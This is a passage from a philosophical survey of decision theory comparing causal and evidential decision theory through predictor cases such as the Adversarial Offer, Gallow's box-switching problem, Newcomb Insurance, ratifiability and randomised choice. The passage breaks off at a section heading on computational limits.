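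Spencer, who rejects CDT, finds this defence convincing for a variant of Ahmed's case that involves a sure loss. The transparent box now holds $10, and the opaque box holds either $50 or a debt of $50. Taking both boxes and betting "right" loses $15 for certain, while taking one box and betting "wrong" gains $25 for certain. If an agent who follows CDT starts out undecided about what the opaque box holds, she takes the sure loss. Spencer models her two choices as moves in a game between her earlier and later selves. Both want as much money as possible, but they have different beliefs, because the later self knows how many boxes she took and the earlier self doesn't. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, and Spencer sees nothing irrational in either move.

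He argues that the defence fails for the two rooms because the selves don't disagree there. Suppose the agent thinks A and B equally likely to hold the $100. By CDT's formula, both selves assign $50 to entering the second room and taking a box, $40 to entering it and taking the envelope, and $35 to entering the first room. Both rank every option in the second room above the first room, yet she enters the first. The same is true of the opt-out case. If the buyer thinks B1 and B2 equally likely to be empty, and is sure the seller predicted that he would buy one of them, both of his selves assign $0.50 to a plan to buy a box, $0 to a plan to buy nothing and −$0.20 to paying the fee. Both rank paying last, so a conflict between his Monday and Tuesday selves can't explain why he pays.

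Schwarz responds differently in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right on Tuesday. He prefers a form of CDT on which the buyer should stay undecided, and he denies that this form permits any set of choices that adds up to a sure loss here. He thinks buying a box would be stupid, and he has no objection to someone paying the 20 cents if they know they are inclined to buy one.

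### Paying $60 to switch boxes

Rejecting orthodox CDT does not help with a case in Dmitri Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2022). The agent ends up with one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor that is 80% reliable has filled the boxes according to which one it expected her to end up with. If it is wrong, it is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
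|---|---|---|---|
| End up with A | $0 | −$100 | +$100 |
| End up with B | +$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| End up with C | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

The agent tells an assistant which box she wants. Before fetching it, the assistant offers to swap it for the next box in the cycle (A to B, B to C, or C to A) for $60. Suppose she asked for A. If she is sure she will keep it, she thinks the predictor probably expected A, which makes A worth $0 on average and B worth $70. If she is sure she will switch, she thinks the predictor probably expected B, which makes A worth −$70 on average and B worth $0. Either way, B looks $70 better than A, so she expects to gain $10 by paying $60 to switch. The same reasoning applies if she asked for B or C.

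Unlike the buyer on Tuesday, she has a stable choice here, because switching looks better whether or not she expects to switch. Gallow therefore needs only the weak principle that an agent should take one of two options if it looks better whichever one she expects to take. He rejects orthodox CDT but accepts this principle, as do many others who have proposed revisions of CDT to deal with unstable decisions.

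The box she ends up with is worth $0 on average, so she loses an average of $60. She could have got that box without paying by asking for it first and then refusing to switch. Knowing about the assistant's offer in advance doesn't help, because she will want to switch whichever box she names. Gallow denies that causal decision theorists can defend this loss with their usual reply, that the predictor left them less money. He says that someone who never paid to switch would do better with the same money in the boxes.

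Gallow defends the agent as the victim of an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by grazing one more animal. An agent who can't bind her future self is like those herders, so a series of rational choices can lead her to predictable ruin. Gallow also points out that EDT has predictable losses of its own in other sequences, and *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes one. But he acknowledges that causal decision theorists who excuse the $60 loss in this way have to give up Ian Wells's argument against EDT, which is that its followers end up predictably poorer in a series of choices.

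When Gallow raised the case in September 2021, in the comments on Schwarz's post *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz called it "still worrying" and agreed that it seemed to break a principle of dynamic consistency. In the later post he rejects Gallow's explanation, arguing that a tragedy of the commons can't arise among people who care only about the total good of the group, and that the agent's two selves both care only about her total payoff. Spencer's game suggests that selves with the same aim can still work against each other if their beliefs differ. But Schwarz also argues that the selves agree in this case. If the agent knows that she is going to switch, she can tell even before she names a box that switching will be the better choice.

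Schwarz himself thinks the setup favours people who follow EDT, as Newcomb's problem does, but less obviously. To keep the example simple, suppose the predictor is never wrong and two people both ask for A. The one who follows CDT will switch to B, and the predictor has foreseen this, so A holds a bill for $100 and B holds nothing. The one who follows EDT will keep A, so for her A is empty and B holds $100. The follower of CDT is right to switch, because she loses $60 and would have lost $100 by keeping A.

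Schwarz's comparison depends on grouping people by the box they asked for first. Lewis compares people who faced the same boxes, which gives a different result. Someone who asks for A and switches to B faces the same contents as someone who asks for B and keeps it, because the predictor expected both to end up with B. Both leave with the same empty box, but the one who follows CDT has paid $60 more for it.

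## Could a seller predict a buyer well enough?

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the most convincing defence of CDT would be to show that no one can set up the Adversarial Offer. A causal decision theorist might claim that no seller could predict him. He would have to be very hard to predict, because a seller can make money with any accuracy above one half. She might achieve that accuracy using statistics about how people choose. If the buyer is software, she could run the program. She might also simulate a human buyer's mind, with technology that no one yet has.

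### Patterns in people's choices

Oesterheld and Conitzer's evidence about people comes from rock-paper-scissors, in which most players follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. They cite an online program that guesses a player's next move from his earlier moves and from data on other players. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost, which is about 62 wins in every 100 rounds that weren't draws. Someone who played it at the stakes of the earlier bet, winning $6 or losing $5, would lose an average of 79 cents on each of those rounds.

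This is good evidence that people are predictable when they have little reason not to be. Visitors to a website probably play for fun, and the program has many moves by the same player to work from. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer makes one choice, for money, and knows that someone has tried to predict it.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came closer to that situation in an experiment published in 1992, which the statistician Radford Neal re-examines in *When to take one box, when to take two* (August 2026). After 40 people had answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, the experimenters gave them a version of Newcomb's problem with about a dollar at stake. They said that a computer program had predicted each person's choice from the earlier answers. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have identified 70%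 of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. The rule also does little better overall than predicting "one box" for everyone. It was correct for 28 of the participants, and predicting "one box" every time would have been correct for 26, since 65% of them took one box.

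The cruder method would be useless if buyers knew about it. Suppose 65% of buyers take B1, so the seller always predicts B1. She is right 65% of the time, but a buyer who knows she always predicts B1 expects B1 to be empty and B2 to be full. He buys B2 and gains $2, as both EDT and CDT recommend. As with the rock-paper-scissors bet, the seller's predictions have to be accurate even given everything the buyer knows.

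Neal makes this an explicit condition of Newcomb's problem. Let R be the predictor's overall accuracy, C the event that the prediction is correct, and B everything the participant knows while deliberating. The condition is that, for each option A,

P(C | A & B) = R

B includes where the participant lives, whether he has a headache, which arguments he has just thought of and what he knows about the predictor's method. A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger fails the condition even though its predictor is 99% accurate. The predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so before she chooses she can work out that the opaque box is empty. She then learns nothing more about the box from her choice, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

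Neal argues that a predictor could meet the condition with ordinary statistics. The predictor sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. It would be a strange coincidence if one-boxing were equally common in every category. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor who always forecasts the more common choice in a person's category correctly predicts about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, he can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. He is then right 77% of the time, whichever choice a person makes.

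Collecting the data would be the hard part. What people say about a hypothetical choice is a poor guide to what they would do with real money, so the predictor has to watch people make real choices while believing that his predictions are accurate. Since his predictions would not be accurate at first, he would have to fake his record, then adjust the accuracy he claims until it matches the accuracy he can achieve. This would take money and a willingness to deceive people, but no new technology.

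Whether the condition holds depends mostly on what the participant doesn't know. Someone who knows his category and how the predictor treats it is in the same position as the philosophy student. The condition holds exactly for someone who has no idea of his category. Neal also calculates the intermediate case, where a participant knows his category but not how its members tend to choose. If the predictor is 70% accurate and there are two equally common categories, the participant should still think the prediction is 70% likely to be right. With the same predictor, if the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, a member of the larger should think it 72% likely to be right, and a member of the smaller 63%.

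The biggest threat to the condition is what participants know about themselves. A person who thinks of an unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor who knows only his category foresaw it. In one of Neal's calculations, someone with a trait that only a fifth of people share, and that the predictor ignores, should put the accuracy at 56% instead of 70%. The original Adversarial Offer would then fail, because a buyer who thought the seller 56% accurate would expect to gain 0.44 × $3 − $1 = $0.32 by buying a box, even under EDT. The seller could fix this by cutting the prize to $2.10, but only if she knew how accurate he thought she was.

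Neal claims only that it is easy to imagine such a case without fantastic elements, and says that whether anyone could produce one is an empirical question. He defends CDT and thinks it rational to take both boxes when the predictor uses categories, so he has no reason to exaggerate what predictors can do.

His paper describes an even simpler method, in which the predictor makes no forecasts about individuals. The opaque box holds the million for everyone if most people take one box, and for no one if most people take two. Participants know that, say, 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. Someone who considers himself typical should then be 80% confident that his own choice is the majority's.

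A seller could adapt this method to the Adversarial Offer, although the adaptation is not Neal's. Suppose she finds that 75% of buyers take the same box. She leaves that box empty for everyone and puts $3 in the other. Using only market research, she makes an average of 25 cents a sale, as in the original offer. A buyer who doesn't know which box is popular thinks each is equally likely to hold the $3, so under CDT he buys. Once he has bought, he should be 75% confident that he picked the popular box. Everyone faces the same boxes in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem too, so two-boxers there always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. In this offer, people who buy still do worse on average than those who decline.

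### A buyer who keeps changing his mind

The market research would be useless if buyers who thought carefully lost the habit it had found. Decision instability might cause this, because a buyer who leans towards either box has evidence that it is the popular one.

Neal uses instability of this sort to argue that no one could set up Newcomb Insurance without simulating people's thoughts. This is Ahmed's case in which the agent takes one box or both and then bets on whether the prediction was right. Suppose the agent uses CDT to choose a plan for both steps at the start. Any plan that includes a bet on "right" is worse than some other plan whatever the prediction was, so he compares the two plans that include a bet on "wrong". With Ahmed's payoffs, and with p as the agent's credence that the predictor expected one box, their values are

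U(one box, "wrong") = $75

U(both boxes, "wrong") = $175p − $25(1 − p) = $200p − $25

The plans are equally good when p is 1/2. When p is higher, he prefers both boxes, but leaning towards both is evidence that the predictor expected it, which lowers p. When p is below 1/2, he prefers one box, and leaning that way raises p again.

To see how such a person would ever decide, Neal gives him a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches it. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and whatever the display shows when the time runs out becomes his choice, but he can't tell exactly when that will be. He presses the button again and again, and the display shows each number about half the time. As far as he can tell, his final choice is random. If the predictor can't foresee it either, the choice and the prediction are independent. With q as the chance that he takes one box, the predictor's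 accuracy is

R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This equals 1/2 when p is 1/2, whatever q is. But in Newcomb Insurance, R has to be above 0.75 for the agent to have a reason to bet on "right" at the second step. A more accurate predictor would have to foresee the timing of the button presses, which might depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the whole person.

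He doesn't mention the Adversarial Offer in his argument, but a seller there might face the same obstacle. If a buyer switched between B1 and B2 until a clock stopped him, and she could only guess which box he would stop on, he would gain 50 cents on average.

But orthodox CDT tells the buyer to choose by the credences he has, so a buyer who does the calculation once, picks a box and pays for it has followed the theory without having to keep pressing the button. A seller might use statistics to predict him quite well. She also needs far less accuracy than the predictor in Newcomb Insurance. A choice can seem random to the buyer and still be slightly predictable to the seller, for instance if he tends to linger on the left-hand box. If that made her right 52% of the time, she could still profit by offering a smaller prize. So the argument shows only that CDT buyers who never stop reconsidering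 and have no such bias might be safe from a seller with a database.

### Running the buyer's program

A defender of CDT could reply that the buyers who lose money aren't following the theory, because following it requires being unpredictable to the seller, either by out-thinking her often enough or by acting randomly enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer test this idea on a buyer that is a deterministic computer program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. A seller who has the source code can run the program and see which box it will buy, so it can't out-think her, however clever it is.

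The idea of predicting a program from its source code is older than the Adversarial Offer. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a researcher who obtains the code of a stock-trading program and uses it to blackmail the program. They assume "for simplicity" that he predicts it perfectly, but add that perfection isn't needed, giving the example of programmers who know their own system well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. They stipulate both figures, so neither is evidence of how predictable real programs are.

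Having the code may not be enough either, since a program's output also depends on its input. Neal grants that someone could predict a program perfectly by running a duplicate on a faster computer, provided the program deliberates in an artificial environment that the predictor can also duplicate. A video feed from the outside world could make the prediction wrong. He sets programs aside because he thinks Newcomb's problem is about how human beings should decide. Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer isn't restricted to human buyers.

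Oesterheld has described how a seller could make her accuracy exactly 75%. She runs an identical copy of the buyer's program and then flips a coin twice. Unless both flips come up tails, she uses the copy's choice as her prediction. If both do, which happens a quarter of the time, she flips once more to pick one of the two options that the copy didn't choose. For a program that buys B1, her prediction is

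B1 with probability 0.75

B2 with probability 0.125

neither with probability 0.125

The buyer can know all of this without knowing what his own program will do. If he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box, his credence that she predicted B1 is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.4375, and the same for B2. So he gives B1 a 0.5625 chance of being full, and under CDT he expects buying it to gain him 0.5625 × $3 − $1, or about 69 cents.

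The coins show that the case as described is coherent, even though in practice a seller would hardly discard a perfect prediction when she could use it to take the buyer's whole dollar every time. They also satisfy Neal's condition exactly, because all the seller's errors come from coins that the buyer never sees. Nothing he knows about himself can therefore make an error more or less likely.

The defender's remaining option is to insist that a program whose code the seller knows cannot follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this conclusion unsatisfactory. Even a very simple program can apply CDT's formula in full when the seller knows its code. It gives each of the three possible predictions a credence of 1/3, calculates the value of each option, and breaks ties in alphabetical order. Each box then has a 2/3 chance of holding $3 and looks worth $1 more than its price, so the program buys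 B1. Copying the code doesn't change the program, so if it was following CDT before the seller copied the file, it would be odd to say that it stopped when she did.

A defender of CDT can make a stronger case by objecting to the program's credences. Anyone who knows that the program breaks ties alphabetically should expect the seller to predict B1, and giving all three predictions equal credence fails to take this into account. But if the program raises its credence that she predicted B1, it will buy B2, and the corrected credence will be wrong. No credences can both reflect what the program will do and lead it to do that. (Whether a program could compute its own choice in time is a separate question.) If CDT requires such credences, the defender is right that no deterministic program can satisfy CDT when facing this seller.

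This keeps CDT from recommending a losing purchase, but leaves it with no recommendation at all. Someone writing the buyer's program still has to decide what it should do. One of the options costs nothing, and a theory that doesn't recommend it is of little help to the programmer.

### Could the buyer be the seller's copy?

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the point about programs to people. If a person's choices are deterministic, a seller could in principle predict them by making or emulating an atom-by-atom copy of that person. Neal agrees that near-perfect prediction of people, such as 99.99% accuracy, would need something like this. Some people's choices depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks during a calculation. No set of categories could capture that, so the predictor would have to simulate both the person's brain and the room they are in.

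Current technology cannot come close to simulating a buyer's brain, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, because no one can duplicate an unknown quantum state exactly. We don't know whether the coarser features of a brain, which might be measurable, determine its choices closely enough. Neal suspects that a simulation could closely resemble the original person but, for some people, would still have a significant chance of choosing differently. Such errors might keep a predictor from reaching 99.99% accuracy, but a seller could tolerate many of them.

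A simulation this good gives the defender of CDT a new reply. Neal assumes that a mind is a matter of how a system functions, so that a detailed simulation of a person is conscious too. While deliberating, you then can't tell whether you are the real person or the copy. If you are the copy, the predictor hasn't filled the boxes yet, and your choice causes what goes into them. Neal also assumes that the copy wants the real person to get the money. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box costs the real person $1,000 if you are real and gains him $1,000,000 if you are the copy. With a credence of 1/2 in each, CDT puts the advantage of taking one box at

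1/2 × (−$1,000) + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

So CDT recommends one-boxing, and its followers no longer leave poorer than the one-boxers. This result depends on the copy being conscious and caring about the real person. A copy who cared nothing for the real person would have no stake in the boxes, so you should choose as if you were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and it can't be sure that it isn't him. If the simulation isn't conscious, you know that you are real, and Neal would treat the case like prediction from categories.

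One might hope that the same reply would make a CDT buyer decline the Adversarial Offer. The following arithmetic is an application of Neal's method and does not come from his paper. Suppose the seller runs one copy of the buyer and predicts whatever it chooses. The buyer has a credence of 1/2 that he is the copy, he cares about the real buyer's money either way, and, as CDT requires, he treats the other one's choice as fixed. If the other one declines, buying B1 gains the real buyer $2 if you are real, because both boxes are full. If you are the copy, it gains him nothing, because he doesn't buy. The average is $1. The other averages follow in the same way:

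| Your choice | The other buys B1 | The other buys B2 | The other declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$1 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$1 |
| Decline | +$1 | +$1 | $0 |

If you expect the other one to buy, and think either box equally likely, buying is worth 50 cents and declining is worth $1, so you should decline. If you expect the other one to decline, buying is worth $1 and declining is worth nothing, so you should buy. Declining helps only if you are the copy, since it then causes the seller to fill both boxes, and only if the real buyer goes on to buy one. But because the copy is so like you, leaning towards declining is evidence that the other one will decline too, which is a reason to buy. Leaning towards B1 is also unstable, because it makes B2 look worth $2.

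The only balance in which both follow the same rule is for each to decline with probability 1/3 and buy each box with probability 1/3. To check this, let d be the probability that the other one declines, and suppose he otherwise picks either box with equal probability:

Value of declining: (1 − d) × $1

Value of buying a box: d × $1 + (1 − d) × $0.50

These are equal when d is 1/3, and each option is then worth about 67 cents. But the buyer in the Adversarial Offer has no way to randomise that the seller can't predict. If he did, and both he and the copy used it in this way, the copy's choice would match his only a third of the time, and the seller would no longer be predicting him. Using Oesterheld's coin flips to reduce a faithful copy's accuracy to 75% lowers the balancing value of d to 2/15 but does not remove the instability.

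The reply works much better in Newcomb Insurance. Neal finds that if the predictor uses a simulation, taking one box and betting on "right" still looks best once you expect the other one to do the same. That plan is then worth about $125, and no other plan can be worth more. The Adversarial Offer has no such stable plan, and changing your credence that you are the copy would not create one. Let c be that credence. If you expect the other one to decline, buying a box is worth (1 − c) × $2 and declining is worth nothing, so buying looks better unless you are certain that you are the copy.

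## Can the buyer escape by choosing at random?

A buyer with a fair coin that the seller cannot predict can beat the Adversarial Offer. He buys B1 on heads and B2 on tails. If she predicted that he would buy a box, one box is empty and the other holds $3, and the coin picks the full one half the time:

1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

If she predicted that he would buy neither, both boxes are full and he gains $2. She is now right about his purchase at most half the time, so on average she loses at least 50 cents a sale instead of making 25 cents.

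It might seem that CDT is safe wherever coins are available. But orthodox CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer the coin.

### Why the coin never comes out ahead

Under CDT, the value of tossing the coin is the average of the values of the two purchases:

U(coin) = 1/2 × U(B1) + 1/2 × U(B2)

A buyer values a coin flip between the boxes at the average of his expected gains from them, which can't be higher than the larger gain. The buyer who expected to gain 50 cents from B1 and 80 cents from B2 values the flip at 65 cents, so he buys B2. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he will consider randomising only if he is indifferent between the boxes, and even then the flip only ties with them.

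If tossing the coin ties with his other options, he may toss it but doesn't have to. Suppose B1, B2 and the coin all look worth 50 cents to him. If he breaks ties alphabetically, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's simple program does, he buys B1 and loses money as before.

The seller can also remove the tie by always putting an extra cent in B1. The same buyer then values B1 at 51 cents, B2 at 50 and the coin at 50.5, so he buys B1. He would be indifferent again only if his credence that she predicted B1 were about 0.5017, and orthodox CDT doesn't require him to have that credence.

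Under EDT, the coin is the best option, worth 50 cents compared with −25 cents for buying a box outright. The coin helps because it breaks the correlation between the buyer's choice and the seller's prediction. CDT leaves that correlation out, so by its calculation the buyer gains nothing from breaking it.

### Ratifiability

Ratificationists do have a reason to favour the coin. They are causal decision theorists who accept only ratifiable options, which are those that CDT still ranks best, or tied for best, once the agent believes he will choose them.

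The table below shows how the buyer in the Adversarial Offer should value each option, given what he believes he will do. The values hold if the seller, when she is wrong, is equally likely to have predicted either of the two options he doesn't take, and if she is equally likely to have predicted either box when he tosses a coin.

| He believes he will | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of declining |
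|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 |
| Buy B2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |
| Toss a fair coin | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |

The first three rows show decision instability, so neither buying a particular box nor declining is ratifiable. But if the buyer expects to toss the coin, the toss is worth 50 cents and no other option is worth more, so the 50-50 mixture is ratifiable.

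The requirement also solves the problem raised by the extra cent. If the seller's chance of predicting B1 matches the buyer's chance of buying it, the buyer can restore the tie by buying B1 with probability 0.5017, and this mixture is ratifiable.

Some philosophers object to defending CDT with mixed choices. Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace propose that deliberation about an unstable decision ends in a mixed choice. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that their proposal calculates expected utilities incorrectly in many such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer object on more practical grounds that a decision theory should also work for agents who expect to be somewhat predictable. A buyer who cannot randomise has no ratifiable option, so ratificationism gives him no guidance.

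### Paying for the coin

A fee of even one cent makes the coin toss unratifiable. If the buyer expects to toss, he values each box at 50 cents and the toss at only 49. Orthodox CDT also rejects the toss, because whatever his credences, it is worth a cent less than the average of the two boxes. He would therefore buy a box outright and lose an average of 25 cents, although tossing the coin would gain him an average of 49 cents after the fee.

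Ahmed built a counterexample to CDT on the same feature. In his "Dicing with Death" (2014), the man in Damascus can pay a merchant a small fee to toss a coin that decides which city he goes to. Death can predict whether he will accept but not how the coin will land. Score survival as 10 and death as 0, let d be the fee, and let q be the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus. Then

U(Aleppo) = 10q

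U(Damascus) = 10(1 − q)

U(coin) = 5 − d

The values of the two cities average 5, so at least one of them is always higher than the value of paying for the coin, and CDT never recommends paying. But if Death almost never mispredicts a direct choice, going straight to either city means almost certain death, while the coin gives the man an even chance of surviving. Ahmed thinks paying for it is obviously rational.

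Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the calculation but disputes this verdict. One reply is that the man doesn't need the merchant, since he could toss the penny himself. He might not even need the penny, because careful deliberation by CDT leaves him exactly undecided between the cities, and whatever then makes him choose one will look random to him. The philosopher William Harper described such a person as having reasoned himself into becoming a chance device.

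Ahmed's case works only if Death can predict how this indecision ends, although the man can't. Lu doubts that Death could. Statistics about the man's past would not help, because he has never been in this situation. A simulation of his deliberation would get only as far as the tie.

Neither obstacle seems decisive. Neal's predictor, who sorts people into categories, needs data about similar people in the same situation, not about one person's past. A copy of a deterministic program would predict the program's choice in a tie, because it would break ties by the same rule.

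Schwarz, in a reply that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, works out how the two theories do under different assumptions about what Death can predict:

| What Death can predict | Average score under CDT | Average score under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

By this count, EDT does better only if Death can predict how the man's indecision will end but not how the coin will land. The comparison slightly favors CDT, because if Death can't predict how the indecision will end, a follower of EDT who could choose to stay undecided would do so and would also score 5.

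Schwarz admits that the one case in which EDT does better is awkward for CDT, because neither indecision nor any choice is stable. If the man is undecided, and Death has foreseen how his indecision will end, he can be sure of dying, so any definite choice looks better. If he is sure he will pay for the coin, going straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance of survival without the fee.

Schwarz tries to make refusing the coin seem less absurd by supposing that the man would lose his arms if he tossed it. Someone confident of tossing would then see a good reason to go straight to Aleppo. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may have nothing to recommend here, or may need an extra rule for ranking unstable choices. A rule that ranked them by expected value would put tossing the coin first, which is close to what Ahmed originally said.

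Lu tries to explain away the intuition in favour of paying with a story about a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of his shot at the last moment but leaves him with a small scar. If the goalkeeper predicts shots by watching the kicker's muscles, the kicker should use the gadget. CDT implies this too, because the gadget stops those observations from helping the goalkeeper. Suppose instead that the goalkeeper predicts the shot as the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar the kicker without helping him, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper.

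The story is unlikely to persuade anyone who takes the 99% record seriously. Against a goalkeeper with his eyes closed, kickers without the gadget score once in a hundred attempts, and kickers with it would score half the time. CDT and EDT already disagree about whether that is a reason to use the gadget.

### How the seller can respond to a coin

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a seller can still take the buyer's money even if the coin is free and he uses it whenever he is indifferent. She can't predict how the coin will land, but his decision to toss it should be as predictable as any other. She could therefore leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise.

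This leaves the buyer without a ratifiable option. If he expects to toss the coin, he should be 75% confident that both boxes are empty. Either box is then worth at most 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he would rather decline. Declining and buying a particular box are unratifiable for the same reasons as before. A ratificationist could reply that the buyer should be able to hide that he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that one could equally say that Newcomb-like problems are impossible or irrelevant.

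But the seller may not make any money this way. The original argument relied on the buyer knowing that at least one box was full, and now both may be empty. Let r be his credence that she predicted he would randomise. His credences that each box is full now add up to at least 1 − r, so the better box looks worth at least

(1 − r)/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 − $1.50r

This is positive only if r is below 1/3. If the buyer thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that the seller expected him to randomise, he may decline under CDT and keep his dollar.

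The seller can counter randomising if she can watch the buyer choose. She might see him take out a coin, or a scanner might detect the brain activity of someone thinking "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". If she notices him randomising, she removes the money from both boxes. Otherwise she leaves them as she filled them, based on her prediction of what he would end up buying. Tossing a coin now causes the boxes to be empty, and CDT takes that effect into account. If she always notices, a toss always loses him $1, so he rules it out. That leaves the original three options, and he buys a box and loses an average of 25 cents.

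She doesn't have to be good at noticing. Suppose he thinks the boxes equally likely to be full and gives her only a 1% chance of catching him. A toss is then worth

0.99 × $1.50 − $1 = $0.485

Either box seems worth 50 cents to the buyer, so he buys one without flipping a coin. As with the one-cent fee, he avoids a tiny cost and gives up a coin flip that would have made him money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting whether a buyer is randomising is less realistic than predicting his choice, though one might object that no seller could detect it. The scheme does lose one attractive feature of the original offer, that the contents of the boxes are settled before the buyer chooses. The seller also punishes him for how he chooses, and not just for what he chooses, which a defender of CDT may call unfair.

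A seller who can't watch him could raise the prize instead. She again leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise, but she offers enough to make up for his fear that she has done so. The better box has at least a (1 − r)/2 chance of being full, so it looks worth buying if the prize is above $2/(1 − r). If r is 0.4, the prize must be above $3.33, and a seller who is right 75% of the time makes a profit as long as it is below $4. With a prize of $3.60:

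Buyer's estimate for the better box: at least 0.3 × $3.60 − $1 = $0.08

Seller's average profit: at least $1 − 0.25 × $3.60 = $0.10

She makes this profit even if he tosses the coin, because three-quarters of the time she has foreseen the toss and left both boxes empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer only outline this scheme. She has to know how suspicious he is, and if r is 0.5 or more, she could lose money by offering a prize large enough to guarantee that he buys.

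### A seller who can only take samples

The seller must distinguish a buyer who always takes B1 from one who takes B2 once in a billion choices if she is to leave the boxes empty for everyone who randomises. She might do this by analysing the buyer's source code. She can't do it reliably if she can only run the code a finite number of times and see what it buys.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study problems in which an agent's rewards depend both on what it does and on the probabilities with which it chooses. A problem is continuous if the rewards, and any later situations the agent faces, vary continuously with those probabilities. Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous problem has a ratifiable mixture, which may be a single option chosen with certainty. They add that even a predictor with the agent's source code may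 be unable to work out the exact probabilities, but it can always estimate them by sampling. Sampling makes the problem continuous, because a slight change in the mixture only slightly changes the chance of seeing any particular set of samples.

The proof looks for a mixture that is a best response to itself. For any mixture m, suppose the seller has filled the boxes as she would for a buyer who uses m, and let B(m) be the set of mixtures that CDT then ranks best. This set has three properties:

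- It is never empty, because at least one of a finite number of options must be best.
- It contains every mixture of its members, because mixing options that tie for best costs nothing.
- If a series of mixtures approaches m, and best responses to them approach n, then n is a best response to m. This is where the proof needs continuity.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem (1941) then guarantees that some mixture m* belongs to B(m*). A buyer who expects to use m* has nothing better to switch to, so m* is ratifiable. Halpern's *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (2018) also gives sufficient conditions for a ratifiable option to exist.

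A seller who could detect any amount of randomising would break the continuity condition. If the buyer takes B1 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise takes B2, the seller leaves both boxes empty, and his best response is to decline. The same is true at 0.999999. But if he takes B1 with probability exactly 1, the seller fills B2, and his best response changes from declining to buying B2.

A small example, which isn't from the paper, shows how sampling limits the seller. She runs the buyer's program twice, with fresh coin tosses each time. If both runs make the same choice, she treats it as her prediction and fills the boxes as usual. If they differ, she leaves both boxes empty. Suppose the program declines with probability d and buys each box with probability b. Then B1 is full if both runs bought B2 or both declined, so buying it is worth, in dollars,

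3(b² + d²) − 1

The same is true of B2. This value is zero when d is about 0.527 and b is about 0.237. Buying and declining are then equally good, so the mixture is ratifiable and the buyer breaks even on average.

The theorem doesn't help every follower of CDT. It assumes that the buyer can randomise, and a program using pseudorandom numbers may not count as randomising if the seller can compute them too. It also doesn't cover a seller who sees the coin, since she responds to more than the probabilities of his choices. And orthodox CDT doesn't require him to choose a ratifiable mixture even when one exists.

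A ratifiable mixture also isn't always the most profitable one. Against the seller who takes two samples, a program that declined 80% of the time and bought each box 10% of the time would make 19 cents on average. This mixture isn't ratifiable, because a buyer who expected to use it would value each box at 95 cents more than its price and so would buy one with certainty. Bell and colleagues make the same point about their version of Newcomb's problem, in which always taking one box earns the most but only two-boxing is ratifiable.

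They mainly study programs that learn the value of each action by trial and error. They prove that if such a program keeps its estimates accurate, increasingly favours the actions it rates highest, and settles on a mixture, that mixture must be ratifiable. Some programs never settle. In Death in Damascus, for example, the only ratifiable mixture is 50-50, and a program that nearly always takes the action it currently rates higher can't stay there. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats these results as a reason to evaluate whole policies directly instead of learning a value for each action.

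## What limits does computation set on the seller and the buyer?

A buyer who cannot toss a coin might instead run a copy of the seller's program. If he finds that she predicted B1, he buys B2, and her prediction is wrong. So a seller who is always right and a buyer who can always compute her prediction cannot both exist.

### Who finishes calculating first

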